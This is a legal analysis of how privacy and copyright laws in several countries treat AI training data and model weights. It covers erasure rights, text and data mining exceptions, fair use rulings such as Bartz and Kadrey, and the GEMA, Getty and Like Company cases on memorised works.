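South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act gives people the right to access, correct and delete their data, and to make a company stop processing it. In 2024 the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), issued guidance that lets developers rely on legitimate interest to train on public personal data if they adopt safeguards. A developer could include Marrenby's newspaper story in a training corpus on that basis.

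In August 2025 the PIPC published further guidance on developing and using generative AI. Under this guidance, a developer that can't carry out a request in the training data or the model because of technical limits should tell the person why and protect them in another way, such as filtering the output. Marrenby would get an explanation and probably a filter. The guidance is close to CNIL's approach in France. But it doesn't change the statute, and a court could decide that the statute requires more.

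The PIPC has been stricter where a company built a model from data it should never have received. Kakao Pay, a payment service, had sent Alipay data on about 40 million users without their consent. Alipay used the data to build a model that scored how likely customers were to have too little money for a payment. In January 2025 the PIPC ordered Alipay to destroy the model. As in the FTC's cases, the model had a narrow purpose and depended on the disputed data.

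### India, Brazil and Canada

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 gives people a right to correction and erasure, but only for data they consented to share or provided voluntarily. The Act excludes data that the person made public or that someone published under a legal duty, so the court notice about Marrenby would probably fall outside it. The Act may cover the newspaper story, and a developer may struggle to find a legal basis for scraping it, but Marrenby's erasure right doesn't apply because she never consented. These rights take effect only in May 2027, under the timetable the government published in November 2025. The government's best-known action on AI models concerned reliability, not erasure. In March 2024 the IT ministry told platforms to get permission before offering insufficiently tested models to Indian users, then dropped that demand two weeks later.

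Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) lets people have unnecessary, excessive or unlawfully processed data deleted, along with most data processed with their consent. The law also protects public data, and a company that uses them must consider why they were made public, whether it is acting in good faith, and the public interest in their availability. Marrenby could argue that a court announces a bankruptcy to inform creditors, not to train chatbots. She couldn't rely on the passage of time alone, because Brazil's Supreme Federal Court rejected a general right to be forgotten in 2021. In July 2024 the data protection authority, ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, but did not make it remove anything from finished models. ANPD lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform people better and make it easier for them to object.

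Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, PIPEDA, has no general right to erasure. People can have inaccurate information amended, which may mean deleting it, and companies should destroy, erase or anonymise information they no longer need. The law's exception to consent for public information is narrow. A company may use a court record only for a purpose directly related to the record's purpose, and a newspaper story only if the person supplied the information. Training a chatbot on Marrenby's bankruptcy probably meets neither condition. In 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators concluded that Clearview AI had unlawfully scraped Canadians' photographs for its face recognition system. They told it to delete the images and the numerical descriptions of faces made from them. Clearview refused, and the provincial regulators issued binding orders. Those demands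 covered the database the system searched, not the weights of the network that analysed the faces. In 2025 an Alberta judge ruled that the province's definition of publicly available information was unconstitutionally narrow, so the protection for published facts may weaken there.

### The six countries compared

Most of these answers about weights are inferences from general privacy statutes. Only Japan's regulator has published a specific test for trained parameters.

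| Country | Is there a right? | Does it reach weights? | What if removal is infeasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes; people can also refuse further use of public information | Probably, if someone can recover the person's information from them; the law does not say how to test this | The company must stop all handling except storage and security; it is unclear whether a filter is enough |
| Japan | Correction of false data; cessation of use or erasure on listed grounds | Rarely; parameters with no remaining correspondence to an individual are not personal information, and the rights cover only searchable data | The company may protect the person by other measures |
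| South Korea | Yes, to correction, deletion and suspension of processing | Possibly, within technical limits | The guidance expects an explanation and an alternative such as filtering |
| India | From May 2027, for data provided with consent or voluntarily | Unsettled; the right does not cover most scraped data | No specific rule |
| Brazil | Yes, mainly for excessive, unlawful or consent-based data | Unsettled | The company must explain why it cannot act at once; the law has no general exemption |
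| Canada | No general right; correction, and disposal of data no longer needed | Unsettled | No specific rule |

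## Which countries allow training on copyrighted works, and on what terms?

Odile Marrenby's complaint falls under privacy law, but the songwriter behind "Lanterns on the Weir" has a copyright complaint because a developer copied her lyrics without asking or paying. Building a training corpus requires copying the works in it, so the developer needs either a licence or an exception to copyright.

Japan and Singapore have broad copyright exceptions that cover commercial training. The EU has one too, but rightholders can opt out. American courts decide case by case, China has no express exception, and the UK and Australia have so far declined to create one for commercial training.

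| Place | Is commercial training allowed without a licence? | Can the rightholder opt out? | Must access be lawful? | How long may the developer keep copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably | Yes, except from scientific research | Yes | As long as mining requires; longer for research |
| Japan | Yes, with two limits | No | Not expressly | No fixed period, but not for enjoyment |
| Singapore | Yes | No, not even by contract | Yes | No fixed period, but only for the analysis |
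| US | Depends on fair use | No formal right | Disputed | Depends on fair use |
| China | Unsettled | No specific rule | Yes | No specific rule |
| UK | No, only non-commercial research | Not from that research | Yes | No fixed period, but only for that research |
| Australia | No | Not needed | No exception to attach a condition to | No exception to attach a limit to |

### The EU's two mining exceptions

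The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works they can lawfully access for the purpose of scientific research. Rightholders can't opt out, and a contract term that forbids such mining is unenforceable. These organisations may keep securely stored copies for further research, including checking their results.

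Anyone, including companies, can use Article 4, but its conditions are stricter. The developer must have lawful access, the rightholder must not have reserved the right to mine, and the developer may keep the copies only for as long as it needs them for mining.

Lawful access includes access to content that is freely available online. That covers a licensed lyrics site, but the directive doesn't make clear whether it covers an unlicensed site that is open to anyone. The directive is also vague about how long developers may keep copies. A developer that finishes one model in March and plans to train another in September can argue that it still needs the lyrics. Since developers nearly always plan another model, the limit would have little effect on that reading. On a stricter reading, the developer would have to delete the lyrics after the March run and copy them again for the next one, by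 which time the songwriter might have opted out.

Lawyers also dispute whether Article 4 covers generative AI at all. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025) that it does. He reasons that training is an automated technique that analyses text to generate information, and that the directive's definition isn't limited to particular kinds of software. He also points out that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 didn't apply to their training.

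Opponents reply that generative training goes well beyond earlier forms of mining and that its products can compete with the works it used. Hacker accepts that both concerns are valid but thinks a payment scheme would address them better than a narrow reading of the exception. Hacker seems to be right about the wording. But an exception for extracting patterns is harder to apply once a model has memorised a whole chorus. A Munich court refused to apply it to memorised lyrics in a 2025 case that the collecting society GEMA brought against OpenAI.

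The EU's Court of Justice may not soon settle the question of training on copyrighted works. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026), who advises the Court, called the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible.

### What counts as a valid opt-out

The directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to reserve rights in works on the public internet. German law requires such reservations to be machine-readable, and the photographer Robert Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION depends partly on what "machine-readable" means.

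LAION is a non-profit association that publishes free datasets for AI research. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* describes how LAION built one with nearly six billion pairs of images and texts. LAION downloaded each picture, used software to check whether the picture matched its description, and recorded the web address and description if it did. The dataset does not contain the pictures. Kneschke's photograph came from the website of a picture agency whose terms banned bots.

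A bot that doesn't read English prose would miss a ban written as a sentence in the terms of use. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, which doesn't let rightsholders opt out. But the court suggested that a ban written in prose might count as machine-readable because AI software can understand it. The appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025. It was not persuaded that software could reliably have interpreted the agency's ban in 2021, when LAION downloaded the photograph.

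On that reasoning, the same sentence in a website's terms could be invalid in 2021 and valid in 2026, since current models can easily read such terms. This favours rightholders, who wouldn't need to learn any code. Developers can object that reading every site's terms takes far more work than checking a short standard file, and that software will sometimes misread the terms.

The songwriter's opt-out on her own website also doesn't automatically appear on the several hundred other pages that carry her lyrics, so a developer's bot could obey every opt-out it encountered and still collect the song many times. Several groups are working on standards that would attach the opt-out to the work as well as to a web address.

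Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that downloading the photograph was a reproduction, so LAION needs a copyright exception. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining requires large amounts of data, so comparing one picture with one caption doesn't qualify. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining because it produces the information that the two match. LAION has the stronger argument, at least if one considers the whole project rather than each photograph separately.

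Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for a decision. The case may continue after that, since Koch said the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice. The case concerns only the making of the dataset, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether anyone later trained a model on it.

### Japan's two limits

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work in any way necessary for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or sentiments it expresses, and lists data analysis as an example. Listening to a song counts as enjoyment, but calculating which words tend to follow others in its lyrics does not. The exception covers commercial use and gives copyright holders no right to opt out. Because it permits use "in any way", a company can also share a dataset with other developers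 for the same purpose.

The first limit is that the exception fails if one of the developer's purposes is to let people enjoy the work, even if there are others. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy, gave examples in its 2024 guidance, *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*. Enjoyment is a purpose when someone trains a model on a small set of works so that it will reproduce their creative expression, or copies documents into a retrieval index so that a chatbot can show users substantial parts of them.

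This limit depends on what the developer intended when it copied the work. A developer that collected the lyrics with trillions of other tokens, and never wanted the model to reproduce them, probably stays within the exception even if the model memorises the chorus. The songwriter could still sue over an answer that reproduces it. Frequent copies in the output would be evidence of the developer's intent, particularly if the developer knew about them and carried on.

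Even when a use involves no enjoyment of the work, the exception doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, considering the kind of work and how the developer uses it. The agency's clearest example is a developer copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis, because the developer takes the product without paying for it. The guidance extends this to some websites that block AI crawlers, if there are signs that the owner plans to sell the material as such a database. A technical block can therefore matter in Japan, but only as evidence of a market, so it gives no legal protection to a songwriter who simply dislikes AI.

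The agency doesn't treat competition from AI-made songs in the same style as unreasonable harm, because copyright does not protect style. Many creators would regard such competition as the main harm. Article 30-4 also doesn't expressly require developers to have lawful access to the works. The guidance warns developers against knowingly collecting works from pirate sites and says that doing so could make them more likely to be liable if the model later produces infringing copies.

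### Singapore's bar on contracting out

Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including for commercial purposes. The Act's definition covers using a work as an example to improve how a computer program handles that kind of material, and its illustration is training a program to recognise images. This definition fits model training better than the EU's definition of text and data mining does.

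In Singapore, rightholders can't opt out, and section 187 voids any contract term that excludes or restricts this exception. If a lyrics site charges for access and its terms prohibit AI training, a developer there can still subscribe and copy "Lanterns on the Weir" into its corpus. But the developer can't bypass the paywall, because the exception requires lawful access. The site can therefore charge for access, but not separately for training.

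Singapore has stricter rules than Japan on the source and sharing of copies. If the source was itself an infringing copy, the developer must not have known this. If the copy came from a flagrantly infringing website, the developer must also have had no reasonable way of knowing what kind of site it was. A developer that downloaded a well-known pirate library would struggle to meet that condition. Developers may share their copies only for verifying the results or for joint research, so they can't publish the corpus. The law sets no deadline for deleting the copies, but developers can't use them for anything else.

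### Fair use in the two California rulings

The US has no mining exception. A developer sued for copying has to show fair use, and judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character
- the nature of the work, since creative works get more protection than factual ones
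- how much of the work the developer used
- the effect on the market for the work

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to language models in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was highly transformative and fair. He also found it fair for Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and throw away the paper, because each scan replaced a copy that Anthropic owned. But he held that downloading more than seven million pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

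The writers who sued Anthropic in *Bartz* argued that its chatbot would flood the market with competing books, but they did not allege that it had given users copies of their own books. Alsup compared the argument about competition to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison with teaching two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, because a teacher can't help one person produce countless books in a small fraction of the usual time. He thought a flood of AI-written books could harm the market for an author's work even if none of them copied a sentence from it, and that this would make unlicensed training unlawful in many circumstances. Meta still won because the 13 authors who sued had presented almost no evidence of this harm. The ruling did not declare Meta's training lawful in general.

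The authors' argument about memorisation also failed, because their expert could not get Meta's models to produce more than 50 words from any of their books. This fits the low figures that Cooper and colleagues found for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, though the owner of *Harry Potter* would have had much better evidence.

The two judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup considered the downloading separately from the training, while Chhabria treated both as part of a single process whose final purpose was transformative. US law is therefore unsettled on whether a developer needs lawful access to the works it trains on.

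### What Anthropic had to destroy

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. American law allows damages of at least $750 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. With about 482,000 books in the case, damages could have ranged from roughly $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

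Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and the copies it had made from them, subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence. It did not have to destroy or retrain a model. The authors gave up only claims over past conduct and kept any claims about the models' outputs.

Anthropic's settlement required less deletion than the Federal Trade Commission's settlements did. Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos, whereas Anthropic had to delete only the pirated files and copies. Alsup had already found the training lawful, so only the claims over the library were left to settle. The settlement pays authors but does not require Anthropic to remove their books from the model's weights.

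### Why the ROSS ruling leaves generative models open

The first American appeals court to decide a case about AI training and fair use ruled against the developer. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote the Third Circuit's opinion of 29 September in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. ROSS had commissioned about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judgments, graded by how well they answered it. The memo writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. The appeal concerned 2,243 headnotes that ROSS had clearly copied.

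ROSS's search engine answered users' questions with passages from judgments, which nobody owns, and never showed them Westlaw's headnotes. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use but considered its purpose. Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so ROSS's use was "minimally transformative, at best".

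The court also found that ROSS had taken more than it needed. ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free judgments, but using the headnotes was easier. In assessing the effect on the market, the court noted that ROSS had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and that some law firms had switched. Only the nature of the headnotes, which were published and largely factual, slightly favoured ROSS.

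Bibas (2025) had reached the same result in the trial court after changing his mind about his 2023 ruling. He found for ROSS on how much it took, since it never showed the headnotes to users, but the appeals court disagreed. He also counted harm to a possible market for AI training data. Klehr's *In a first of its kind ruling* calls that point very useful to people suing AI developers. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. They were concerned that the argument is circular, because a developer owes a fee only if its use isn't fair.

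None of this decides whether a developer may train a chatbot on "Lanterns on the Weir". Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS's system was not generative and created no new expression, and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS also copied from one competitor to sell much the same service, which made it an unusually clear substitute. A chatbot helps with tax forms and computer code as well as lyrics, so a court would have to choose which of its purposes to compare with the song's. The ruling binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but many of the large cases against AI developers are in California and New York.

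The reasoning in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* may still matter elsewhere. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, argues that it should worry generative AI companies (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance criticises the ruling as a disservice to fair use (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026).

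Madigan's worry seems justified for some products. If a company trains a music generator on songs to sell songs to the same listeners, a court that considers the final product as well as the training will probably find similar purposes. The developer's best reply is that it had to copy the protected works. ROSS could have used free judgments, but a developer training a model on current English may have no free substitute for works still in copyright. Rightholders would answer that the developer could buy licences. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) counts dozens of pending American lawsuits in which courts may have to choose between these positions.

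### China's courts

China's Copyright Law lists the permitted uses of a work, and commercial AI training isn't among them. The Interim Measures on generative AI require developers to train on data from lawful sources without infringing intellectual property rights, but don't specify what counts as infringement. The two best-known rulings are about platforms and concern pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero.

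In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website generated Ultraman pictures with a model supplied by another business. The court ordered the company to block such pictures, for example by filtering keywords, and to pay 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400. It refused the rightholder's request to have the Ultraman images deleted from the training data, because the company had not trained the model.

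The other platform, in Hangzhou, let users upload pictures to train a small add-on to an image model, which they could share. Some of these add-ons produced images of Ultraman. In September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for helping users infringe, since it profited from the service and should have noticed such a famous character. The court awarded 30,000 yuan, and an appeal court upheld the ruling that December.

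The first Hangzhou court also favoured a lenient approach to training in general and a stricter one to output. It suggested that training could be a reasonable use if its purpose isn't to reproduce a work's original expression and it doesn't unreasonably harm the owner. These conditions closely resemble Japan's two limits. But the case didn't require the court to decide whether a developer may train a general-purpose model on unlicensed works, and Chinese courts don't have to follow one another's rulings as American courts do. Developers in China also have no statutory exception to rely on.

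### The UK and Australia

Since 2014, UK law has let people copy works for computational analysis if they have lawful access and are doing non-commercial research. Contracts can't override this exception. Anyone who copies works in the UK to train a commercial model needs a licence or another exception.

In December 2024 the UK government proposed, as its preferred option, a copyright exception for commercial AI training that rights holders could opt out of, similar to Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive. Musicians and writers campaigned against it. Of those who answered the government's online questionnaire, 3% supported the proposal and 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't measure public opinion. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to report on the subject. In its March 2026 report, the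 government no longer had a preferred option and proposed no immediate change to the law.

British courts haven't settled whether developers may train AI models on copyrighted works without permission. Getty Images dropped its claim about training during its 2025 trial against Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK.

Australia has been more definite. Its copyright law has no data mining exception and permits unlicensed use only for particular purposes, such as study, criticism and news reporting. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, asked whether to add an exception for AI. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out that October and asked an existing group of industry and creative representatives to consider a paid licensing system instead. Australia therefore gives the songwriter a stronger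 formal position than any other country discussed here, but this may not help her much if the developer does its copying in Singapore.

### The economic case and the creators' reply

Supporters of permissive rules argue that licensing a corpus with millions of authors is impractical. Any owner could refuse or hold out for more money, and finding them all might cost more than the licences. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded study for the Lisbon Council think tank, estimates that AI would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's economic output by 2035 if mining were unrestricted. Under the present opt-out, the EU would keep €942 billion of that compared with a rule requiring permission for every work. Biga calls the remaining €258 billion the price of letting creators reserve their rights.

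These figures depend heavily on how much a licensing rule would slow AI down in Europe. A factory in Poland can become more productive with a model trained in Japan or the US, so Europe could restrict training and still keep most of the benefits of using AI. Biga's own warning that developers would move to more permissive countries supports this objection. Such a move is a good reason to expect fewer AI laboratories in Europe, but a weaker reason to expect €942 billion less output.

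Biga also argues that creators remain protected when a model's output copies their work. That helps the songwriter if a chatbot prints her chorus, but not if people generate new songs instead of buying ones like hers, which is the kind of harm Chhabria described.

The International Federation of Reproduction Rights Organisations (IFRRO), whose members collect licence fees for authors and publishers, produced a study in October 2026 with Eleonora Rosati, a law professor at Stockholm University. *When AI builds on others' works* reports that more than nine in ten respondents to a survey of IFRRO's member organisations agreed that generative AI had already reduced earnings. CISAC, a confederation of collecting societies, paid the consultancy PMP Strategy for a 2024 forecast that AI could cost music creators 24% of their revenue by 2028.

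IFRRO surveyed organisations that would collect the licence fees, so they have as much at stake as Meta does. Their agreement that earnings have fallen doesn't show by how much, or whether AI is the cause. The study's other finding, that a market for training licences already exists and is growing, is more useful because it weakens the claim that licensing is impossible. However, deals with large publishers don't show that a developer could find and pay the writer of every blog post.

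Hacker prefers to keep the EU's exception and make developers pay, through a statutory royalty or a levy that collecting societies distribute. A committee appointed by India's government proposed a similar compulsory licence in December 2025. Under such a scheme, the songwriter would receive some money but could no longer refuse to let developers train on her work.

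## Are the trained weights themselves a copy of the works?

A developer can lawfully copy "Lanterns on the Weir" into a corpus in Singapore, train a model there, and then put the weights on a server in Frankfurt. If the weights contain the chorus in a form that counts as a copy, loading them onto that server makes another copy in Germany. Every country that hosts or imports the model could then act against it under its own law, even if the training was lawful where it happened.

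If the weights are a copy of the works, the developer needs a licence, unlearning that works, or a new model, because filtering the model's output leaves the copy in place. In that case, anyone who downloads published weights also makes a copy of the works.

Courts in London and Munich reached opposite results on this question within a week of each other in November 2025.

### Nine German songs

GEMA, the German collecting society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI*, GEMA argued that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics and that users could get them back with fairly simple prompts. GEMA's prompts asked, for example, for the words of a particular song.

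OpenAI repeated its position that its models don't store particular texts, and argued that users, who write the prompts, are responsible for the answers.

The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the matches were too long and detailed to be a coincidence. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court also referred to the token probabilities in memorised text, which were often close to 100%. Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) explains that the court treated the fixation of the lyrics in the model as one reproduction and their appearance in an answer as another.

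EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". The court saw no reason to exclude a text that exists only as probability values, since people also need a machine to listen to an MP3 file.

OpenAI relied on the EU's text and data mining exception. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies a developer makes to build a corpus, but held that it does not cover lyrics left in the finished model, because they no longer serve any analysis. It distinguished the Hamburg ruling on LAION because that case concerned the making of a dataset.

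The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and its answers, to disclose how it had used them, and to pay damages. It rejected only GEMA's claim that garbled versions of the lyrics had violated the authors' personality rights. GEMA sued under German copyright law, so the order concerns acts in Germany. The order does not require OpenAI to destroy or retrain a model, though OpenAI might have to if it can't remove the lyrics and doesn't buy a licence. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026.

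Critics have attacked the court's inference from ChatGPT's outputs to what its weights contain. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* points out that all the evidence concerned what ChatGPT could be induced to output. That is true, but the inference seems sound for long passages that the chatbot did not get from the prompt or the web. The harder question is whether the ability to regenerate a text should count as holding a copy of it.

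### A melody instead of a text

The same chamber of the Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose software turns short prompts into songs. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". This time GEMA claimed only the music, not the lyrics. Suno had trained on millions of recordings taken from YouTube, and its model was stored on servers in Germany.

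GEMA gave the model the lyrics, the title and a style, but didn't specify melody, harmony or rhythm. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the court reasoned that lyrics affect where the stresses fall, but the same words would fit countless tunes. If the model still produced the original melody, the court concluded, the melody had to come from the model.

Suno argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of its training data. The court answered that GEMA had claimed only that the weights held these six works, and that models are more likely to retain works that appear often in the training data. Cooper and colleagues' measurements on books agree with this.

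The court also dropped the idea that the weights must contain a complete copy. In the OpenAI case it had described the lyrics as taken over "completely", but audio models discard fine detail by design. The test now depends on which parts of a work the weights retain, not how much of it. The court compared the model to a JPEG picture, which is still a copy although its information is scattered through the file, and to an MP3, which is still a copy although it leaves out sounds that people can't hear.

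These comparisons are fair up to a point. An MP3 plays the same song every time, whereas GEMA repeated each identical prompt between 4 and 176 times and documented the closest matches. The court said that repetition doesn't steer a model, because the prompt, the weights and the probabilities stay the same. That is correct, but picking the best of as many as 176 attempts makes a chance resemblance more likely, although a note-for-note match over a whole melody is still very hard to attribute to chance. A good check would have been to run the same number of prompts for similar songs released after Suno's training ended, as those researchers did with books. The court declined to appoint an expert, saying that Suno had neither engaged with the studies in evidence nor offered another explanation.

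The court repeated that the mining exception covers the copies needed to analyse works but not works that end up in the weights. Suno could not have used the exception anyway, because it had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading and so lacked lawful access. The court added that if current technology can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all.

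That remark could matter more than the rest of the judgment. Open Future had read the OpenAI ruling as confirming that developers may train under the exception as long as the model memorises nothing. Nobody has shown how to train a large general-purpose model that meets this condition, so the exception might not cover any such model in practice.

MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* is more optimistic about the technology. It describes a training method that leaves some tokens out of the predictions the model is trained to make, so the model never learns a passage in full and should make a mistake when it reaches a gap. For "Lanterns on the Weir", the developer would have to leave out the same tokens in all several hundred copies, because otherwise the model could learn from one page what it missed on another. A developer could also try unlearning, but would then have to persuade a court that a little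 further training won't bring the lyrics back.

The court held Suno liable for offering the model as well. In its view, a company that puts a model online holds the memorised works ready for the public, whether or not anyone retrieves them. Filtering the model's answers might therefore not be enough to avoid liability. The finding depended on the model having memorised the works and on the works appearing in response to open-ended prompts. If infringing answers appear only when users push the model towards them, a court would have to assess the provider under the stricter conditions for intermediaries.

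The court also ruled on Suno's training in the United States, which raises separate questions about which country's law applies. Suno can appeal the whole judgment.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about training and about copyright in the pictures the model produced. Its remaining copyright claim was about importing the model.

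Under British law, importing an "infringing copy" into the UK for business purposes infringes copyright if the importer knows or has reason to believe that it is one. An imported article can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights qualified because training the model in the UK would have involved copying Getty's photographs. On this argument, the weights could be an infringing copy even if they contained none of the photographs.

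Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's claim that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy on 4 November 2025. She agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloaded file can be an infringing copy just as a pirated DVD can. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Training on Getty's photographs had altered the weights, but in her view the weights had never stored or reproduced the photographs. They were the product of patterns and features the model had learned.

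Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because early versions of the model had generated some pictures with marks resembling Getty's watermarks. One would expect a model to memorise a watermark that appears on millions of photographs. The generated marks show that these weights could retain a frequently repeated image, but not that they retained any particular photograph.

The Court of Appeal scheduled Getty's appeal for 10 November 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty wanted the court to find that Stability had infringed its copyright in the UK. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December.

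If Getty wins on its original argument, British law would go further than the Munich rulings. In Munich, GEMA had to show that the model had memorised particular works. On Getty's reading, a model that had memorised nothing could still be an infringing copy because of how the developer made it. The UK has no exception for commercial training, so that reading could expose importers of most general-purpose models to liability.

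### Different law or different evidence?

Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* contrasts the London ruling with the one against OpenAI and predicts that an international consensus is years away. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) also describes potential differences in approach, but says outcomes may depend heavily on the particular model and the evidence about it.

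Most of the gap between the German and English rulings comes from the evidence. GEMA showed the Munich court model outputs that matched its members' lyrics and asked it to infer that the model contained the lyrics. Getty framed its import claim to avoid having to prove that its works were in the model, so the English judge never had to decide what follows when a model reliably reproduces a work. British law defines copying to include storing a work in any medium by electronic means, which leaves plenty of room for the Munich court's reasoning.

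Stable Diffusion might have failed the Munich test for some pictures. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 350,000 of the most frequently repeated images in its training data and recovered about a hundred of them almost exactly. The owner of one of those images could give a British court much better evidence than Getty did, although the experiment suggests that most images could not be recovered.

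The English and Munich courts may still disagree about the law. The English judge distinguished learned patterns from a copy, as OpenAI does. The Munich court held, much as Cooper and Grimmelmann argue, that patterns detailed enough to rebuild a work are a copy of it. The Munich view is more convincing for a text that a model can repeat word for word than for a photograph that it can only imitate loosely. An English case about a clearly memorised work would show whether the two courts differ.

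### The Advocate General's opinion

The EU's Court of Justice could settle this question for EU member states, but the first generative AI case to reach it is poorly suited to doing so. The Hungarian publisher Like Company says Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's news articles and reproduced them in Gemini's answers. The publisher relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

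Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He thinks the Court should not answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles and because training is not an online use of a press publication. He discusses training anyway, "for the sake of completeness". The opinion does not bind the Court. The judges have begun deliberating but have not announced a date for the judgment.

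Szpunar first considers whether training involves copying at all, and answers in a heading that it does. He examines the preparation and training stages together and "the trained model in itself" separately. He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports his overall conclusion that the mining exception generally permits the use of protected works for training, but does not mention memorised works.

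He bases that conclusion on the wording, context and purpose of the exception. He then checks it against the three-step test, a rule in international and EU copyright law that limits every exception. The test allows an exception only in certain special cases, and only if it doesn't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightholder. Szpunar doesn't think the test requires a narrower reading.

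The developer still has to meet the exception's two main conditions. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar considers access unlawful if the developer uses obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypasses technical protection. Rightholders can opt out through robots.txt, a standard file of instructions for bots, or through Google's setting for AI training. Even a sentence in a website's terms of use may be enough if current bots can reliably interpret it. That would help a photographer in Robert Kneschke's position, at least for pictures that developers copy today.

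None of this necessarily contradicts the two Munich rulings, since the Munich court also accepts that the exception can apply to training. The conflict arises over works that remain in the finished model. If every large model memorises something, and this takes its training outside the exception, the exception would hardly ever cover training, which Szpunar says it generally permits. A judgment that followed him would make the Munich court's broadest remark hard to defend.

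The Munich court's narrower point would be easier to defend. The exception limits how long developers may keep copies, which makes sense for a stored corpus that can be deleted after the analysis but little sense for a song inside a model that the developer intends to sell access to for years. One could therefore agree with Szpunar about training and still conclude that a developer needs a licence for a chorus the model has memorised.

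### When the provider answers for an answer

Szpunar concentrates on answers that Gemini writes by retrieving news articles. He identifies two ways in which this can infringe the publisher's right to control reproduction:

- The chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall.
- The answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the reader no longer needs the original.

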